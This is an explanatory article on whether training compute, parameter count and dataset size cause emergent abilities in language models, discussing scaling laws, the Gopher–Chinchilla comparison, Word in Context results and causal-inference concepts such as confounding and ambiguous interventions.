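# Does scale cause new behaviour in AI models? Correlation and causation in training compute, parameter count and dataset size

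## How models are scaled and what is said to appear with scale

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Since the late 2010s, developers have trained ever larger models on more text, using more computing power. The larger models can do things the smaller ones could not, from adding three-digit numbers to answering exam questions in law and history. People often attribute these abilities to scale. Most of the evidence for this causal claim consists of graphs showing that test scores rise with model size, but larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too.

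### What training does

A developer first splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, a token is about 0.7 of a word. The network processes a run of tokens and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right token would have had a higher probability. It repeats this for hundreds of billions of tokens. The procedure doesn't explicitly train the model to do arithmetic or pass exams, so any skill it has in them at the end of this stage is a by-product of predicting text.

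Developers track progress by the pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The error is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The loss cannot reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Three quantities describe how big a training run is. N is the number of parameters, D is the dataset size in tokens, and C is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run takes. "Scale" means all three together. A simple rule ties them to each other, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive it by counting. To process one token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations.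 Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again, 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over the whole dataset

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, matching the figure in OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The count leaves out the attention operation, in which the network relates the tokens of a passage to one another, because attention typically adds less than 10% at these sizes. It also assumes a dense network, which uses every parameter on every token. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those N must count only the parameters in use.

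Under this rule, a developer who enlarges a dense model and keeps the dataset fixed also raises the training compute. Parameter count therefore never increases alone, which makes it harder to tell whether parameters or compute caused a change in behaviour.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss, or some other score, to N, D or C. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell along a power law in each quantity, provided that the other two were not holding the model back. For parameters the fit is

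L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.

Because the exponent is small, the gains are slow and steady. Doubling N reduces the loss by about 5%. The exponent for compute is even smaller, at 0.050, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%. People were impressed that the trends held so regularly over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and two in data. The GPT-3 team then extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

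At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with N and D in it at once, using more than 400 models:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Adding parameters reduces the second term but doesn't change the third.

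The two groups disagreed about how to divide additional compute between model size and data. Under the 2020 fits, a model trained with ten times the compute should have 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, by a little over three times each. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier runs all using the same schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training, which understated what a model could achieve on less data. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it did better on a wide range of tests. Parameter count alone was therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

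These laws predict loss, but they don't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do, which follows a less regular pattern.

### Abilities that appear late

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and tested the models with few-shot prompting. In this method, the prompt contains some solved examples followed by a new problem, and the model's parameters don't change. On two-digit addition, the smallest model got 2% of problems right, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 11.9%, the 13-billion-parameter model 55.5% and the largest 100%. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose later and faster, from under 10% at 13 billion parameters to 80.2% at 175 billion, while loss fell smoothly as model size increased.

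Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected cases like this from across the field. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and add that it therefore could not have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller ones. The idea descends from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" (1972), on how large collections of simple parts behave in ways that the parts alone do not suggest. Wei and colleagues' definition is still the most widely used in the academic literature, according to a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The definition only compares smaller models with larger ones, so an ability would count as emergent even if the larger models had it only because they had trained on better text.

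Each point in the 2022 paper's plots represents a separate, finished model, so a curve does not show one model's progress during training. The horizontal axis shows training compute in factors of ten, and the vertical axis shows the test score. An emergent ability appears as a flat line near the level of guessing, followed by a climb. The point where the climb starts is a threshold in the score. The points are few and far apart because training a large model is so expensive. GPT-3's two largest versions differ by a factor of nearly 14 in compute, with nothing between them, so the three-digit addition results show that the score rose somewhere in that gap, but not whether it rose suddenly or gradually.

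Wei and colleagues list about two dozen entries with the scale at which each ability first showed. Four of them give the range for plain few-shot prompting:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
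| Answering truthfully where people often hold false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The first row marks where the score starts to rise, which is far below mastery. It refers to the same 13-billion-parameter model that got fewer than one in ten three-digit sums right in OpenAI's tests. These numbers also vary between model families. On an arithmetic test that mixes three-digit sums with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while that of LaMDA, a Google model, stayed near zero until 10^23.

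### The Word in Context story

The last row of the table, Word in Context, is the best argument in the 2022 paper for taking scale seriously. In this task, a model must decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Guessing gets 50%. GPT-3 got 49.4% with 32 solved examples in the prompt, and OpenAI's researchers tried several other phrasings of the question without success. BERT-Large, a Google model with about one five-hundredth as many parameters, scored 69.6% after fine-tuning, which means further training on labelled examples of the task.

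The GPT-3 team noticed that their model was also weak at judging whether one sentence implies another, and at other tasks that involve comparing two snippets of text. They suspected the architecture. GPT-3 works from left to right, so it processes the first snippet without access to the second, whereas BERT is bidirectional and can use the text on both sides of every position. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* offers this only as "a possible explanation" and names a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size as a promising thing to try. Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, seemed to support the explanation when it also did no better than chance at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

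Google then trained PaLM, which also processes text from left to right. The 62-billion-parameter version used roughly as much compute as GPT-3. The 540-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, finally did better than chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that scaling the old design further had been enough, without the bidirectional redesign.

The comparison between the two PaLM models is fairly well controlled. They belong to one family and share the main parts of one training recipe. Solving C ≈ 6ND for dataset size, D, with their published figures gives about 780 billion tokens for each, so dataset size hardly changed while parameter count and training compute both rose almost ninefold. The result is good evidence that a left-to-right model can pass the test by prompting alone, which had been in doubt.

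PaLM's above-chance score on Word in Context is weak evidence that architecture never mattered. A bidirectional model might have beaten chance with a tenth of the compute, and the 2022 paper reports no such experiment. BERT-Large scored 69.6% after pre-training with 5.3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of PaLM's compute, but it was both bidirectional and fine-tuned, so its score can't isolate the effect of architecture. The claim that Word in Context "appears at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP" therefore means only that PaLM was the first to beat chance among the left-to-right models tested by prompting by 2022. A direct comparison of PaLM with GPT-3 also combines a threefold difference in parameters, a more than twofold difference in tokens, and a difference in the choice of training text.

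### How firm the thresholds were

Wei and colleagues were more careful than many who later cited them. They write that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data could lower it. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did no better than guessing. PaLM with 62 billion did better, though it was trained with slightly less compute than GPT-3. They suggest that the difference may come from higher-quality data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from architectural details such as splitting numbers into digits. By the backward calculation above, PaLM had also trained on more than two and a half times as many tokens as GPT-3. Nobody knows which of these differences was responsible, because finding out would have meant retraining the model with each one removed in turn, which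 they judged too expensive.

Instruction following has also appeared in smaller models than first reported. The first experiments found that fine-tuning a model on tasks phrased as instructions made it worse at 8 billion parameters and better only at 68 billion. Shortly afterwards, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Since the threshold fell by a factor of six when the recipe changed, it is hard to attribute to size alone.

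The paper also cautions that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump, and notes that one could plot abilities against a model's loss instead of its compute. Its general position is that emergence is best seen as "a function of many correlated variables". This fits poorly with the popular reading of the paper, in which abilities simply switch on once a model is big enough.

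The list is now out of date, and three-digit addition stopped being a test of the best models long ago. In their survey, Berti and colleagues follow the best models on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and abstract puzzles, and warn that even those scores will date quickly. The old cases remain useful because the developers published enough about the models for outsiders to see what changed from one size to the next. Berti and colleagues count 137 emergent abilities in the 2022 paper and its appendices. For most of them, nobody has yet checked whether a specific mechanism inside the network accounts for the behaviour.

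The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 rarely got three-digit addition right, while the 175-billion-parameter version answered four in five problems correctly. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens, so dataset size doesn't explain the improvement. Compute rose almost fourteenfold along with the parameters, but the network also went from 40 layers to 96 and became more than twice as wide, and its developers trained it in larger batches with smaller adjustments at each step. The loss fell as well. Because these things changed together, the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the improvement.

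## What it would take for scale to be a cause

Anyone who says that GPT-3 became good at addition because of its size is claiming that a model with fewer parameters, but otherwise identical, would be worse at addition. Nobody trained that model, so it doesn't appear in a plot of scores against size. The plot shows only the models that developers chose to build, and developers change many things at once. Philosophers and statisticians have precise ways of defining the missing comparison. Their definitions work well for parameter count and dataset size but badly for training compute, which is on the horizontal axis of the best-known plots of emergent abilities.

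### Setting a variable versus observing it

A barometer falls before a storm, so a low reading is a reason to expect one. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm, because air pressure drives both the needle and the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator. P(storm | reading = low), the probability of a storm when someone observes a low reading, is higher than the overall chance of a storm. P(storm | do(reading = low)), the probability when someone sets the reading to low, is equal to the overall chance. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses this example to explain the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if Y would change under the right sort of manipulation of X.

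The philosopher James Woodward spelled out the right sort in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), and Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, restates his conditions. For parameter count and a test score, they come to this:

1. The intervention alone fixes the parameter count, so that its usual causes, such as the developer's budget, no longer affect it.
2. The intervention doesn't affect the score by any route that bypasses the parameter count.
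3. The intervention is statistically independent of everything else that affects the score by another route.

A developer violates the second condition by doubling the parameters and also cleaning the training text more carefully because the larger run is expensive. A developer who enlarges only the designs that did well in early tests violates the third.

Scale can be a cause even if nobody can carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides although no one can move the moon, and we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if someone did. A causal claim about the size of a model that is too expensive to retrain makes sense in the same way, but nobody has a theory as good as Newton's for predicting how a different size would change the model's behaviour.

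### The treatment effect

Statisticians express the same idea through potential outcomes: the result a unit would have with a treatment and the result it would have without it. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply this to the training of large models. Their recipe-specific treatment effect is

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

Here ψ is the training recipe, everything about training that the developers control. The treatment a is a change to that recipe, such as more parameters or an extra source of text. The outcome y is whatever the researcher wants to explain, such as the share of three-digit sums a model gets right. It is written y(a) with the change and y(∅) without it. E is the average over random variation in training. The ideal experiment would train many models with the change and many without it, then subtract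 one average from the other.

GPT-3's arithmetic scores fall well short of this standard. Let ψ be the recipe for the 13-billion-parameter version and a be "raise N to 175 billion and change nothing else". OpenAI's results include only one model for each side of the subtraction, and the larger model was also trained with a different batch size and learning rate.

In the early experiments on instruction following, the same fine-tuning hurt a small model and helped a large one, so the question "does instruction tuning help?" couldn't be answered until someone named the model. Similarly, "does size help?" can't be answered until someone names the training recipe, which is the ψ in the formula. A researcher can average the effect of size over many recipes, but the average may not match the effect for any one of them.

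### A causal graph of a language model

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A small graph for language models needs points for N, D, the composition of the data, the release date, the pre-training loss and the behaviour of interest.

The release date stands for the state of the field at the time. It has arrows to parameter count (N), dataset size (D) and data composition, because later developers have had more money for parameters and tokens and have known more about which text helps. All three have arrows to the loss, which has an arrow to the behaviour. Composition also has an arrow straight to the behaviour, since a few million worked sums could teach a model to add while hardly changing its average error. Experiments have to settle whether N and D need direct arrows to the behaviour too.

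In this graph, release date is a confounder. It influences size and, through the composition of the data, behaviour, so the two would rise together even if size had no effect on behaviour. König and colleagues give a real example. Newer model families need far less compute to reach a given benchmark score, but developers have also been tuning their data towards the benchmarks over the same years, which may explain some of what looks like an improvement in architecture.

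If the confounder is on record, a researcher can correct for it. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, use the standard formula to correct scores on factual questions:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values of z.

The adjustment formula compares models within each value of the confounder z, then weights the results by how common each value is overall. Suppose small models score 10 when trained on old text and 50 when trained on new text, while large models score 20 and 60, so size adds 10 points with either kind of text. If 80% of the small models have old text and 80% of the large ones have new text, the small models average 18 and the large ones 52, a raw gap of 34 points. With equal numbers of small and large models, half of all models have each kind of text, so the formula gives 30 for small models and 40 for large ones.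 The difference is 10 points, the true effect of size.

Unlike a confounder, the loss should be left free to vary when estimating the total effect of N, because it is a mediator: N affects behaviour at least partly by reducing the loss. A researcher who compares only models with equal loss removes that part of the effect, and might conclude that size has no effect when in fact it affects behaviour through the loss. Such a comparison is a good way to test whether N has a direct effect, meaning one that doesn't go through the loss, but a bad way to test whether N has any effect.

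Publication is a common effect of a model's size and its score, since both can influence whether anyone outside the company hears of the model. Suppose a laboratory announces every large model but only those small ones that do surprisingly well. The published small models then score better than small models in general, so a plot of published models understates the effect of size. Selective publication can also overstate the effect. König and colleagues point to evidence that some laboratories test many variants in private and publish only the best score, which favours laboratories that can afford the most attempts. Adding more published models to the plot doesn't correct either bias.

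### Nobody can change compute by itself

The causal graph has no node for training compute because C ≈ 6 × N × D only counts the operations needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens. It can't serve as a causal law linking compute to parameters and tokens. Operations affect the model only through what the developer uses them for, such as training more parameters or processing more tokens. A program that did every calculation twice and discarded one result would double the FLOP and produce the same model.

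"Raise the compute" is an incomplete instruction because the same compute can be divided between parameters and data in different ways. A developer with 10^22 FLOP can train a model with 7 billion parameters on 238 billion tokens, or one with 1 billion parameters on 1.67 trillion tokens. In the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the first model has a smaller penalty for limited size and the second has a smaller penalty for limited training text. The two models need not have equal loss, let alone equal abilities.

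Total cholesterol is an example of this problem. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes hypothetical researchers who find that total cholesterol is correlated with heart disease and recommend lowering it, without knowing that it is the sum of LDL, which promotes the disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In the paper's made-up figures, a patient with medium total cholesterol has a heart-disease risk of 0.8 if LDL is high and HDL is low, but 0.1 if LDL is low and HDL is high. The risk in the whole population is 0.48. Bringing a patient's total to medium could therefore raise the risk by about two-thirds or cut it by about four-fifths, depending on the resulting levels of LDL and HDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

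They also point out that a randomized trial wouldn't expose this problem. Researchers would test a particular diet or drug and report its effect as the effect of total cholesterol. Similarly, researchers running a careful scaling experiment can measure the effect of one way of using compute and report it as "the effect of compute".

A little algebra shows how far the answers can diverge. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: log C = log 6 + log N + log D. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in N adds 20 points to a score and each tenfold increase in D adds 5. If a developer uses a share s of the increase for parameters, so that ten times the compute multiplies N by 10^s and D by 10^(1−s), then the score changes by

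20s + 5(1 − s).

| What the developer does with ten times the compute | s | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters, same tokens (as in the GPT-3 series) | 1 | +20 |
| 5.5 times the parameters, 1.8 times the tokens (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.74 | +16.1 |
| About 3.2 times each (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.5 | +12.5 |
| A tenth of the parameters, a hundred times the tokens | −1 | −10 |

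In the last row the compute goes up and the score goes down. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, derive the general form of this result for linear models, with education and national income among their examples. The effect of an aggregate is a weighted sum of the effects of its parts, and the weights depend on how the intervention moves each part. They conclude that any causal claim about an aggregate assumes a rule for setting the parts, even if nobody states it. There are infinitely many such rules. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) likewise observes that one can raise the average of two components by a given amount while raising one component as far as one likes, provided the other comes down.

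The ambiguity is harmless when the parts don't differ in their effect. In a second version of the cholesterol example, Spirtes and Scheines make the risk depend only on the total, so every combination that adds up to a medium total gives a risk of 0.3, and the question has one answer. In the table above, that would require N and D to be worth the same number of points. One could test this by training models with equal compute but different splits between N and D, and checking whether they behave alike. The comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla comes close to such a test, and Chinchilla did better. Unless some smaller difference between the two was responsible, compute doesn't have one determinate effect on test scores.

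Training compute may have a well-defined effect on outcomes other than a model's behaviour. Dong stresses that an intervention can be well defined for one outcome and ill defined for another. On given hardware, the electricity bill depends on the number of operations and hardly at all on how the developer divided them between parameters and tokens, so we can say that more compute costs more without knowing the split.

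Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute about obesity. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that studies of obesity and mortality don't support meaningful causal conclusions, because "the outcome if this person were not obese" depends on how the person became thinner. They thought researchers should ask about things like diet and exercise instead. Pearl replied in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that do(obesity = x) is well defined however the change is brought about. His answer has some force for obesity, since body fat is a physical state that affects the heart whatever caused it. It doesn't work for compute, because once N, D and the rest of the recipe are fixed, the operation count explains nothing further about the trained model.

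Developers also have an easy remedy that epidemiologists lack: they know N and D exactly and can set both, so they can state both values. Failing that, they can state their scaling recipe, the rule that fixes how the settings change as a model grows. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) notes that if doctors only ever prescribe a restricted set of diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL, replacing the two with their total causes less error. A scaling recipe similarly reduces the error of replacing N and D with compute, because each value of C then corresponds to one N and one D. "Ten times the compute" is therefore a definite instruction within one recipe, but not between two laboratories with different recipes.

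Parameter count is also ambiguous, though less so, because a developer can add parameters by adding layers or by widening existing ones. Dataset size is ambiguous because a trillion tokens can contain almost anything. Every variable in this field has this problem, so it is reasonable to ask that a causal claim specify the change in enough detail that the remaining choices don't affect the outcome much.

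### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

People who argue about whether scale "causes" an ability often disagree about how strong a claim that is. The claim might mean that the ability never appears without scale, that it always appears with scale, or only that scale helped produce it.

For some abilities, the evidence already refutes the two strong claims, that a given scale is sufficient and that it is necessary. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the 62-billion-parameter PaLM succeeded with slightly less training compute, so GPT-3's compute was neither sufficient nor necessary for those tasks. One small model with an ability is enough to refute a claim that greater scale is necessary for it.

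In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie described a kind of cause that is neither necessary nor sufficient for its effect. Suppose investigators conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit, the flammable material nearby and the lack of a working sprinkler were together enough to cause the fire, but would not have been enough without the short circuit. A different set of conditions, such as one that included arson, could also have burned the house down. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

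Size was one part of a combination of conditions that worked for PaLM on Word in Context. The 540-billion-parameter model would have achieved nothing without suitable training text and a workable prompt. With those in place, the ninefold increase from the 62-billion-parameter version seems to have made the difference. Other combinations also work, such as a bidirectional network with fine-tuning, as in BERT-Large. Size still has a real causal role in PaLM's result, even if better data or a different architecture could have taken its place. Many disputes about emergence would shrink if both sides said which conditions they were holding fixed.

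### Substitutes for the ideal experiment

Training dozens of frontier models to measure one effect is out of the question. Researchers therefore use cheaper designs, and König and colleagues sort the ways these can fail into four types of validity, borrowed from the social sciences. Applied to scale, they look like this:

| Validity | What it asks | How a claim about scale can fail |
|---|---|---|
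| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given few and noisy runs? | There is one run per size, and another random seed would have scored differently |
| Internal | Is the association a causal effect? | The larger models are also newer and had better text |
| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe in question? | Growth from 1 to 10 billion parameters helps, but growth from 100 billion to a trillion doesn't |
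| Construct | Do the measured treatment and outcome match the question? | The researcher measures loss, and the question was about arithmetic |

The most common substitute is the proxy model, a small model trained with a scaled-down version of the large model's recipe. Researchers can train many of these and control what differs between them, so statistical and internal validity are usually good. Extrapolating to the large model is riskier. DeepSeek's researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but such extrapolations tend to fail when the composition of the data changes. Only a large run can confirm that a trend found in small models continues.

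Experiments on small models can reveal almost nothing about what causes emergent abilities. Below the size at which the score starts to rise, a model performs at chance whatever the researcher changes, so even a treatment that would matter a great deal in a larger model seems to have no effect. Researchers often measure the loss instead, because it changes smoothly at every size. This replaces a problem of external validity (whether results from small models hold for large ones) with one of construct validity (whether the loss measures the ability). Even with the right outcome, results can depend heavily on how a question is phrased. Cao and colleagues asked BERT-Large which languages people speak, using several phrasings with the same meaning, and its accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 65.4%. Researchers who test each model with only one phrasing could mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect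 of size.

Observational studies use the published sizes, token counts and scores of existing models. These models vary widely in size, and some are larger than any academic group could afford to train. But a causal reading requires exchangeability, meaning that the large models would have scored like the small ones if they had been small. Data on existing models can't test that assumption. Researchers can only correct for confounders that are on record, and developers commonly keep the composition of their data secret. Release dates are public, but comparisons within each year are limited by the range of sizes available, since nobody trained a 500-billion-parameter language model in 2018.

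Two further problems are specific to this field. When developers train a small model on text written by a large one, the small model's score depends partly on the large model's recipe, so the observations aren't independent. And pooling many model families to get a decent sample gives the average effect across them, which is the wrong number for anyone studying a particular family. König and colleagues add that researchers have largely ignored confounding here, even though methods for dealing with it have existed for decades.

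The remaining strategy works inside a single training run. The researcher treats documents like patients in a trial, measures how well the model predicts each one, and compares those that were in the training data with those that weren't. With millions of documents, the estimates are precise. The weakness is that every document changes the same parameters, so including one affects how well the model predicts the others.

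An experiment within a single training run can show a great deal about memorization but almost nothing about the effect of parameter count, which stays fixed throughout the run. Copies of the model saved at different points show how it changes as it trains on more tokens. But a copy saved halfway isn't equivalent to a model trained on half the data, because its learning rate schedule was set for the full run. Hoffmann and colleagues found this problem in the earlier scaling laws.

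### Why a ladder of models is close to an experiment

A ladder is a series of models from one family that one developer trained in several sizes, such as the eight sizes of GPT-3. Ladders are the best commonly available evidence about scale, because the developer sets N directly. The GPT-3 models also came out together, so release date can't explain why the large ones did better, and neither can dataset size. In the graph, the developer has cut the arrow from release date to N.

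A ladder still tests several changes at once, because the developer changes the learning rate (the size of the adjustments at each step) and usually the batch size along with N. The best learning rate usually falls as models grow, so a rate that suits the small model may spoil the large one. "More parameters with the same learning rate" and "more parameters with the best learning rate for each size" are therefore different treatments. The second is closer to what most people mean when they ask what size can do, but it requires trial runs at every size, which nobody can afford for the largest models. Developers extrapolate the learning rate from smaller models, and if the extrapolation is wrong, the error appears in the plot as an effect of size.

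The fixed dataset also limits what can be learned from the GPT-3 series. The smallest model had 2,400 training tokens per parameter and the largest had 1.7, so the curve shows the effect of adding parameters while the number of tokens per parameter falls. If tokens had increased in proportion to parameters, the curve would have been different, and its thresholds would quite possibly have been in other places. Most series also have only one training run per size, so an ability that first appears at a particular size might be due to a favourable random seed.

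When models of different sizes are trained on the same text, the text alone can't explain why they behave differently, but it can determine whether they do. If the 300 billion tokens used to train the GPT-3 models had contained no arithmetic, the largest model might have been no better at addition than the smallest. Comparing these models shows the effect of parameter count only for that text, so a developer using different text would have to train another series of models to measure the effect.

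## Which quantity belongs on the horizontal axis

Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same training compute, but Gopher has four times as many parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues report 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. Whether this difference looks like an effect of scale depends on which quantity a researcher puts on the horizontal axis.

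| Horizontal axis | Gopher | Chinchilla | What the plot shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | The score rises as models shrink |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | The score rises with data |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 | The score jumps almost vertically |
| Perplexity on WikiText103 | 7.75 | 7.16 | The score rises as prediction improves |
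| Year of publication | 2021 | 2022 | The score rises with time |

Perplexity here is the exponential of the model's loss on a set of Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 7.16 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely continuations.

All five rows are correct, but comparing two models can't show which quantity made the difference. The number of training tokens is the obvious candidate, but Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which lowers the loss by itself, and a slightly different mix of text. The perplexity row also needs care because, as Hoffmann and colleagues warn, Chinchilla had four times the training data and may have seen more of the test passages.

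Their smaller experiments show the same thing with many more models. For each of nine compute budgets, they trained models of various sizes, giving each one as many tokens as the budget allowed. For every budget, the final loss plotted against parameter count formed a valley. It fell as models grew, then rose once the larger models had too little text. A researcher who saw only one side of a valley would conclude that adding parameters helps or hurts, depending on the side. On a compute axis, all the models in a valley lie on one vertical line.

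No choice of horizontal axis will rank models in the same order on every behaviour. Gopher and Chinchilla both scored 81.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and their unprompted text was about equally toxic. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Wei and colleagues used training compute as their main horizontal axis and repeated the plots with parameter count. The curves had similar shapes because most developers had raised compute and parameters roughly in proportion. They didn't use dataset size because in many model families every model was trained on the same number of tokens and would sit at the same horizontal position. For MMLU they also tried WikiText103 perplexity, and the curves for the Gopher and Chinchilla families looked much the same. They attributed this to a close correlation between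 perplexity and compute in those models, which they expected to weaken because, for example, a model that can look things up in an external database may reach a low perplexity with much less compute.

Early MMLU results track training compute more closely than parameter count. The GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models that clearly beat guessing had between 70 and 280 billion parameters, a fourfold range, but all used between 3 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The pattern no longer held when developers changed the training data. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and about a thirteenth of the parameters. They attribute this to more training tokens and better filtering of the text.

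### What a logarithmic axis does to a threshold

Training compute varies so widely that nearly everyone plots it on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies it by ten. This changes the look of a curve a great deal. Take two invented scores, one that is proportional to compute and one that gains 20 points with every tenfold increase:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^23 |
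|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score proportional to compute (%) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Score gaining 20 points per tenfold increase (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

On an ordinary axis, the proportional score is a straight line with no apparent threshold. On a logarithmic axis, it stays near zero until about 10^21 and then rises steeply, like the curves in the emergence literature. The other score is straight on the logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis it rises steeply at the left edge and then levels off.

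A logarithmic axis can't create or remove a real threshold. If models score exactly at chance up to some amount of compute and above chance beyond it, that point exists on any axis. But a short test can't distinguish a very low score from zero. A model that gets 0.1% of problems right will get none right on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. On a 10,000-question test it would get about ten right, and the apparent threshold would move to the left even though the models hadn't changed.

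GPT-3's arithmetic scores show both kinds of rise. Between the two largest versions, three-digit addition rose from just under 10% to 80%. A score proportional to compute would have risen from about 6% to 80%, so this famous jump may be no steeper than a straight line on a linear axis. Two-digit addition rose from 11.9% to 55.5% when the model roughly doubled in size, from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. That rise is much steeper than proportional and would look steep on a linear or a logarithmic axis.

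### Loss as the axis

Du and colleagues, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, proposed putting pre-training loss on the horizontal axis instead. The same compute can produce models with different losses, as it did with Gopher and Chinchilla, so they expected loss to be a better measure of how much a model has learned.

The researchers trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and corpus, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers tested copies saved during training. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each had a learning rate schedule matched to the length of its training run, which avoids the flaw that Hoffmann and colleagues found in the earlier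 scaling laws.

Du and colleagues then tested the models on 12 sets of questions, six in each language, on subjects from trivia to mathematics. When they plotted the scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, two of the long runs had indistinguishable scores at a loss of about 2.0, and the correlation between loss and score was −0.994.

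On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, scores in all three long runs stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. The 28 shorter runs stayed near chance on all four. Du and colleagues therefore redefine an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

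Their definition includes the older one as a special case. With the number of tokens fixed, the loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no number of parameters can remove, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold η, then solving L(N) < η gives the parameter count at which it appears:

N > N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Because α is small, a slight change in the loss threshold greatly changes the number of parameters needed to reach it. In the 2020 fit by Kaplan and colleagues, where L∞ is zero, a loss of 2.2 requires 2.7 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 requires 5.1 billion. That fit comes from different text, so the numbers only illustrate the sensitivity. Such sensitivity might explain why an ability appears at very different sizes in different model families, even if it depends on loss in the same way in all of them.

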